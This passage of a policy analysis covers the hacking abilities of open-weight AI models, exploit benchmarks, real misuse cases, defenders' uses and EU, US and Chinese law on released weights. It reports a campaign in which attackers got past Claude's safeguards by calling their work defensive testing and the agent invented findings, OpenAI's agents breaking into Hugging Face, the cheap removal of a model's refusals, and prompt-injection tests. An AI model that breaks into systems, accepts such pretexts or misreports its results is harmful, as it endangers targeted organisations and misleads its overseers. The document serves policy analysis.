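| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai, August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7% | Moonshot, October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0% | Moonshot, October 2026 |
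| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0% | Moonshot, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% | Moonshot, October 2026 |

It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot's settings match those behind K3's 32%. ITHome gives the reasoning effort but not the token limits or number of attempts, and the table has no K3 score to check against. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai measured 24.4% for GLM-5.2, almost the same as the institutes' 24%. This is indirect evidence that developers' scores can be comparable with official ones, though it doesn't show how Moonshot tested its own model. CAISI had measured 21.4% earlier in July, so differences of a few points mean little.

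A rise from 32% to 74.7% in three months is surprising but not implausible. Z.ai raised its score from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months by giving GLM-5.2's base model more post-training, with more environments and tasks. On ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, its models completed 130 tasks within a six-hour budget, up from 39. Z.ai says hacking ability improved faster than it expected during this training. Training a model to persist with long programming jobs may therefore also make it better at hacking. If so, it would be hard for a laboratory to improve one ability without the other.

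K3.1 Pro still trails the newest closed models. ExploitGym shows the gap better than ExploitBench, where Astra has reached the top of the scale. K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.4% for Fable 5.1, 34.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.4% for Astra. The closed models were probably tested with their filters relaxed or turned off, in which case the table understates what K3.1 Pro adds for an attacker who can get only the public versions of those models. Moonshot labels the closed models' scores "with fallback", but Astra could hardly have scored 100% on building exploits if a filter had been passing risky requests to another model.

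K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal exploit test after Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's later training. A 17 October version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If DeepSeek had already published the weights of that version, K3.1 Pro gave attackers less new capability than a comparison with K3 suggests.

### Browser fixes that users don't have yet

When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update. Attackers can study the change to find the flaw. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

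According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), GLM 5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. The attacks could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Each also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Without that flaw, the public fixes might not have been enough to produce a working attack.

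Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. This result can't be compared directly with Epoch's result for GLM-5.3, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch counted whole releases, which can contain several fixes for the model to choose from. For marginal risk, the relevant difference is that anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3, while Anthropic decides who may use Mythos Preview.

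Epoch failed to reproduce the attack on Chrome after spending about $100,000, although a stronger model might succeed. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a Chrome exploit with $20.40 of model use and 20 minutes of a person's attention. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic gave the model two known flaws, so it didn't have to find any itself.

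Companies are slow to install fixes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time to fix a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025. The article describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. If a company takes 43 days to install a fix and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 41 days. Cutting the attacker's time to nine hours adds less than two days of exposure, while halving the company's delay removes about 21. Most organisations can therefore reduce their exposure much more by updating faster than they would if open models were slightly less capable.

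A browser usually updates itself, so its maker controls more of the delay before users get a fix. Firefox had six releases in less than six weeks, or roughly one a week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has about five left to use it. The maker can shorten that period by shipping security updates sooner, or by keeping the corrected code private until the update is ready.

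Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch for safety evaluation and hardening. The median company takes about three times as long to fix a security flaw, so many flaws that were public at launch would still be unfixed when the weights came out.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The first large, mostly autonomous cyberattack on record used a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state backed the attackers. The attackers built software around Claude's coding agent, told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and left an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to it. The agent targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. It also exaggerated and invented findings, so people had to check its work.

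The evidence on open models is thinner. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, because an agent combines a model with a harness, and an open-source harness can run a closed model. The nine-hour exploit is also weak evidence, because an attacker could have built it with a closed model or without AI.

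Investigators are less likely to discover attacks that use open weights. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it took place on Anthropic's service. The company could not have seen the same group running GLM-5.3 on private machines. A small number of known cases is therefore poor evidence that this kind of misuse is rare.

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. They conclude that AI doesn't yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. The Firefox result is an exception, at least in the laboratory, because a user who had installed every available update was still vulnerable.

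### What defenders gain

Security teams handle source code, activity logs and reports of unfixed flaws that their company may not want to send to an outside service. An open-weight model lets them analyse this material on their own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that the company then has to provide its own access controls, logging and monitoring.

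Defenders with their own copy of a model also don't have to worry about losing access to it. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

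Open models are also less likely to refuse legitimate security work. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building exploits without a stated motive. A tester checking whether a flaw in their company's own software is serious can therefore get help without applying for special access, but so can an attacker who doesn't state a motive.

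A security agent also has to read text that attackers may have written, such as e-mails and log entries, so it needs to resist planted instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week while a hospital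 can't. The patching figures support his point about speed. But Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender with enough technical skill can use an open model during an attack, when there may be no time to negotiate access to a closed one.

Open models can also find flaws before attackers do. My Big Plunge reports Z.ai's claim that its models and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, after experts had reviewed the results and removed duplicates. Only 53 of the flaws were public at the time of Z.ai's announcement, because it was still notifying the affected projects. A discovery protects users only after the project fixes the flaw and users install the update. Attackers can also study each published fix, so finding flaws faster could increase the danger for users who update slowly.

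### Biological misuse

Much less is known about how open models affect the risk of biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

The best open models seem close to the closed ones on general biology. In the October table that ITHome reproduces, all six models scored between 78.9 and 81.9 on the BioMysteryBench test. But a good score on a biology benchmark doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

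To estimate the marginal risk, researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Some would have the open model, some a closed model with its safeguards on, and some only the internet. If the group with the open model did no better than the others, publishing the weights would probably add little risk from beginners, though it could still help experts. The hacking results can't replace such a trial, and AISI warns against using its measurements to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

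## Law and policy on released weights

A law on open-weight models can place duties on the developer, companies that host the model, anyone who modifies it, or its users. Developers are few and easy to identify, so most rules start with them. But a developer loses control of a model once the weights are published, so a rule that binds only developers has to take effect before release.

### The European Union

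The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, just as offering it as a paid service does, wherever the company is based. Moonshot is therefore a provider of Kimi K3 in Europe.

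Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* waives the documentation and information duties for a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a European representative for such a model.

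The licence must be free, however. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), it may require credit, but it doesn't qualify if it limits the number of users or makes some of them buy a commercial licence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify. The licences for K3, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 probably don't, because they require large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

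A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is roughly as capable as the most advanced models. Its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though protection from theft has little effect once the weights are public. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

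Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. For a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters, the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts the line at:

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 × 10¹² tokens

If Moonshot trained K3 on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so this figure alone would not settle whether K3 exceeds it. But the guidelines also count other training, including the generation of synthetic data. K3's reinforcement learning may have involved some 3.3 trillion tokens, according to the rough estimate based on its sandboxes. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so this adds 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵.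 K3 is therefore probably over the threshold, and K3.1 Pro is even more likely to be, because it had further training.

The table shows how much training text other models would need to reach the compute threshold. It also includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because California and a Chinese draft rule use that figure.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations |
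|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32B | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42B | 40 trillion | 397 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52B | 32 trillion | 321 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 55B | 30 trillion | 303 trillion |
| MiniMax M4 | 66B | 25 trillion | 253 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95B | 18 trillion | 175 trillion |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 104B | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

People's Daily reports that the Qwen-based model released by Singapore's AI programme in 2025 was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that much text, training every model from Mistral Large 4 down would take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations before any reinforcement learning.

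The rules impose far fewer duties on anyone else. A site such as Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing a developer's weights. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for K3 would be over 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The expert who removed Kimi K2.5's refusals spent less than $500, which buys roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations on rented H100s. The same job on K3 would use thousands of times less compute than the threshold, so the person doing it would have none of a provider's duties.

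The EU relies on a representative to reach a developer abroad, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must appoint one even if the weights are open. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers questions from the Commission's AI Office, and must resign and tell the Office if the developer breaks the rules. A company with no staff or revenue in Europe could still ignore these requirements. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. An order to withdraw a model would work against Moonshot's paid service and European sites that offer the weights, but it wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

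The AI Office soon used the first of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. An open-weight developer can answer the monitoring question only for its own service. A separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named them, and a request doesn't imply a breach.

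No open-weight developer appears to have been publicly fined or found in breach by early December 2026. Staffing may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

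### The United States

American federal policy on the release of models is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing the federal preference for voluntary evaluations.

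The order doesn't mention open weights. The exemption that press reports connect with it comes from a framework that the White House showed to leading AI companies on 4 August. Xinhua, citing unnamed people who spoke to American media, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though one that made a large advance might be included later. The White House doesn't intend to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its wording.

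The exemption changes nobody's legal duties, since even closed developers take part voluntarily. It is still an odd choice, because testing before release matters more for a model that the developer can't withdraw.

On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its commitments, which include monitoring models during training and deployment. A signatory that publishes a model's weights can't monitor copies on other people's machines. The administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

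The federal government has been stricter about its own use of Chinese models. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside products built on its models. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) reports that the order was signed on 24 July and published on 19 October, and that the Pentagon already had a ban. The account is a repost by a partisan site, so its details need checking against the order. Agencies may find it hard to comply with the part about outside products, because the licence doesn't oblige a supplier to disclose which model its service runs on.

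Private companies can still use Chinese models. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make them disclose this use on their websites, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, but officials had not yet punished any. Airbnb, one of the companies that Congress is examining, replied that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American hosts. American hosting keeps customer data away from the developer, but it doesn't address officials' other worry, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology.

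State laws go further than federal policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act has no exemption for open weights, although the framework has to explain only how the developer secures weights it hasn't released. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. A model of K3's size would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, so today's open-weight models are probably below it.

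### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public, so they largely don't apply to a laboratory that only uploads weights for foreign developers. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before it launches.

Official statements have mostly favoured openness. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and Xinhua reports that the World AI Conference adopted a statement describing open source as a vital route to inclusive development. At the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. But in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that Xi's speech also demanded "security and controllability", and concluded that the government wanted both openness and control but hadn't yet decided how to balance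 them.

In October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export controls. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, gives three of the criteria for large models:

- training that took 10²⁶ operations
- two trillion parameters or more
- a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

It is unclear whether a model has to meet one of these criteria or all of them. This matters because K3, M4 and Qwen3.8-Max each have more than two trillion parameters, but probably no open-weight model has reached 10²⁶ operations. Whether a model meets the leaderboard criterion also depends on its competitors. K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, so a few more closed releases could have pushed it out of the top ten with no change in its capabilities.

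The draft would not affect access through websites and paid services, and it reportedly exempts weights that are already public. The commerce ministry promises to clear new open-source releases as soon as a company files. The state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the account as saying that companies can keep selling abroad "as usual".

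Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, while the consultation was still open. So the proposal has not stopped large releases, but it would give the government a way to stop them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open weights, not as a decision to do so.

Some laboratories show signs of caution. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking ability of recent models, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The proposed ban can't explain all of this. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro went on sale only days after the ban was proposed, so the company must have filtered the training data earlier. Alibaba may have withheld the weights because it wanted to charge for its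 best model.

The three systems reach different people:

| | EU | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documentation and copyright duties, plus risk duties for the largest models | Voluntary tests, reportedly not for open weights | Checks before a public service opens; export filing proposed |
| Host | Not a provider just for storing weights | Can't supply DeepSeek products to civilian agencies | Checks if it serves the Chinese public; hosts abroad may need licensed weights |
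| Modifier | Provider duties only above a third of the original compute | No special duties | Checks if the result becomes a public service |
| User | Hacking is a crime | Hacking is a crime, and the order makes AI-assisted cases a priority | Hacking is a crime |
| Measures after release | Fines and removal from the EU market | Procurement bans and prosecution | Action against domestic services; draft exempts public weights |

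### Does a short lag make pauses futile?

If open models are only a few months behind, a closed laboratory that stops training seems to gain nothing, because someone else will soon publish what it held back. Two closed laboratories nevertheless paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its upcoming models for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

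Suppose the closed laboratory is *L* months ahead and pauses for *P* months. Let *d* be the share of the open laboratories' progress that depends on new work by the leader. Its lead after the pause is:

L − (1 − d)P

If a lab has a six-month lead and its followers are fully independent (*d* = 0), a two-week pause reduces the lead to 5.5 months and a six-month pause eliminates it. If half of the followers' progress depends on the leader (*d* = 0.5), three months of the lead remain after a six-month pause, and only a year-long pause eliminates it. Pauses as short as those of 2026 therefore leave most of the lead intact, even on the pessimistic assumption that followers are fully independent. The argument that pausing is futile applies to long pauses, and its strength there depends on *d*.

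We can't infer *d* from the steady lag, because a laboratory would stay six months behind whether it copies everything or started six months late and works independently at the same speed.

The best recent evidence is Reuters' interviews with people close to the companies, reproduced in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late, and another said they had slowed Moonshot too. If so, *d* is above zero. But the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has attributed K3's performance to its own changes in architecture.

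This is also evidence about blocking access to models, which is different from pausing training. A laboratory that stops training usually keeps selling its current model, so rivals can keep learning from it. They would slow down only after learning most of what they could from that model, and would then need new ideas or another model to learn from. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has already begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to use. One company's pause would therefore slow open models much less than a pause by all the leading closed laboratories.

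How much a short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for a pause also depends on the pause's purpose. OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. It needed time to contain its systems, and would have needed it even if the nearest open model had been years behind. A short lag means such a pause costs the company more money, but doesn't make it less useful. The lag is a much stronger objection to a pause meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, because that pause works only until someone else publishes a model with the same ability.

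### Comparing the proposals

In a **staged release**, a developer first offers the model through its own service, lets outsiders test it and publishes the weights later. Unless someone has the power to block publication, the tests can only warn defenders, but that warning is useful, and more so if the wait is longer. Moonshot published K3's weights only four days after UK AISI and CAISI reported the model's hacking abilities. With a wait of 43 days, the median time companies take to fix a critical flaw, many would have repaired the flaws that the model could exploit. Waiting also costs the developer little, because it can sell access in the meantime.

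The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust permission they want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, if they release capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule. Each release would follow an independent risk evaluation. This could win back developers who now choose Chinese models. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish, and that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow.

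**Capability thresholds.** A rule could forbid publishing the weights of any model that passes a certain test, such as completing a simulated network attack in half of its attempts. This would measure danger more directly than a compute threshold, which goes out of date as training improves. Moonshot estimates that K3's design needs only 40% of the compute that K2's would for the same result, so 10²⁵ operations now produce a much better model than they did in 2025. But a test can miss abilities that a better harness or some fine-tuning would bring out. An evaluator can fine-tune the model before testing it and leave a margin for abilities the test still misses, though this makes tests slower and more expensive. The threshold also has to be absolute, unlike Moonshot's own standard for hacking ability, which rises as closed models improve.

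**Duties on hosts.** Governments could require hosts to know their large customers, filter requests and report attacks. This would cover most use of the biggest models, because few people can run K3 themselves. Determined attackers would run their own copy or rent from a host in another country. Ding and Anderson mention a CrowdStrike finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Even so, these duties would make attacks more expensive for people without their own hardware. They will do less as smaller models improve, since those run on machines an individual can buy.

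**Compute controls.** On 16 November the United States announced limits on remote access to advanced chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). The limits took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent chips they couldn't import. Operators outside the United States now need a licence for arrangements above roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, 750 of these chips would take about 116 days to repeat K2's pre-training and more than a year to train a model of K3's size on the same text. Companies under the limit can therefore still fine-tune models and run small experiments, but training a new flagship model would be very slow.

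The effect on Moonshot could be large, because it rents its chips and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times, the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The long-term danger for the United States is that the controls create customers for Chinese chips. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Freedom Bunker repeats a report that Huawei's engineers have worked in DeepSeek's offices on the design of its next chips. The person who described Moonshot's operations thinks that capacity in China couldn't yet replace what the company would lose. Compute controls therefore probably delay new models, perhaps by half a year per generation. They don't affect weights that are already public, and they slow harmless models as much as dangerous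 ones.

Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. It also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Better defences protect against attacks using any model, whoever published it, and don't need China's cooperation. However, finding more flaws doesn't help organisations that are slow to install the fixes. Spending on automatic updates, and on staff for organisations that have none, would address this. The order is weak on this point because, on grants, it only asks the budget office to determine whether existing programmes have money available for tools that detect flaws. Software patching also doesn't protect against biological weapons, which need their own defences.

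The US and Chinese governments could agree that neither will allow the publication of weights above a certain level of danger. This would be much easier to check than an agreement about training, because each government could download and test any weights released to the public in the other country. Many people doubt that either would keep such a promise, since neither can inspect the other's training runs, but checking publication doesn't require that inspection. A violation would be known within days, although by then nobody could undo it.

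National interests may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than verification. China presents open models as a benefit it offers to poorer countries, and Uuk reports that the United States opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Labs in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights, so an agreement between two countries would leave gaps. Still, worries about cyberattacks have already led both the American and Chinese governments to try to control who abroad gets their strongest models, the United States with its June order to Anthropic and China with its October draft. A rule limited to models that can break into well-defended networks on their own would restrict very little that the two governments aren't already trying to restrict.
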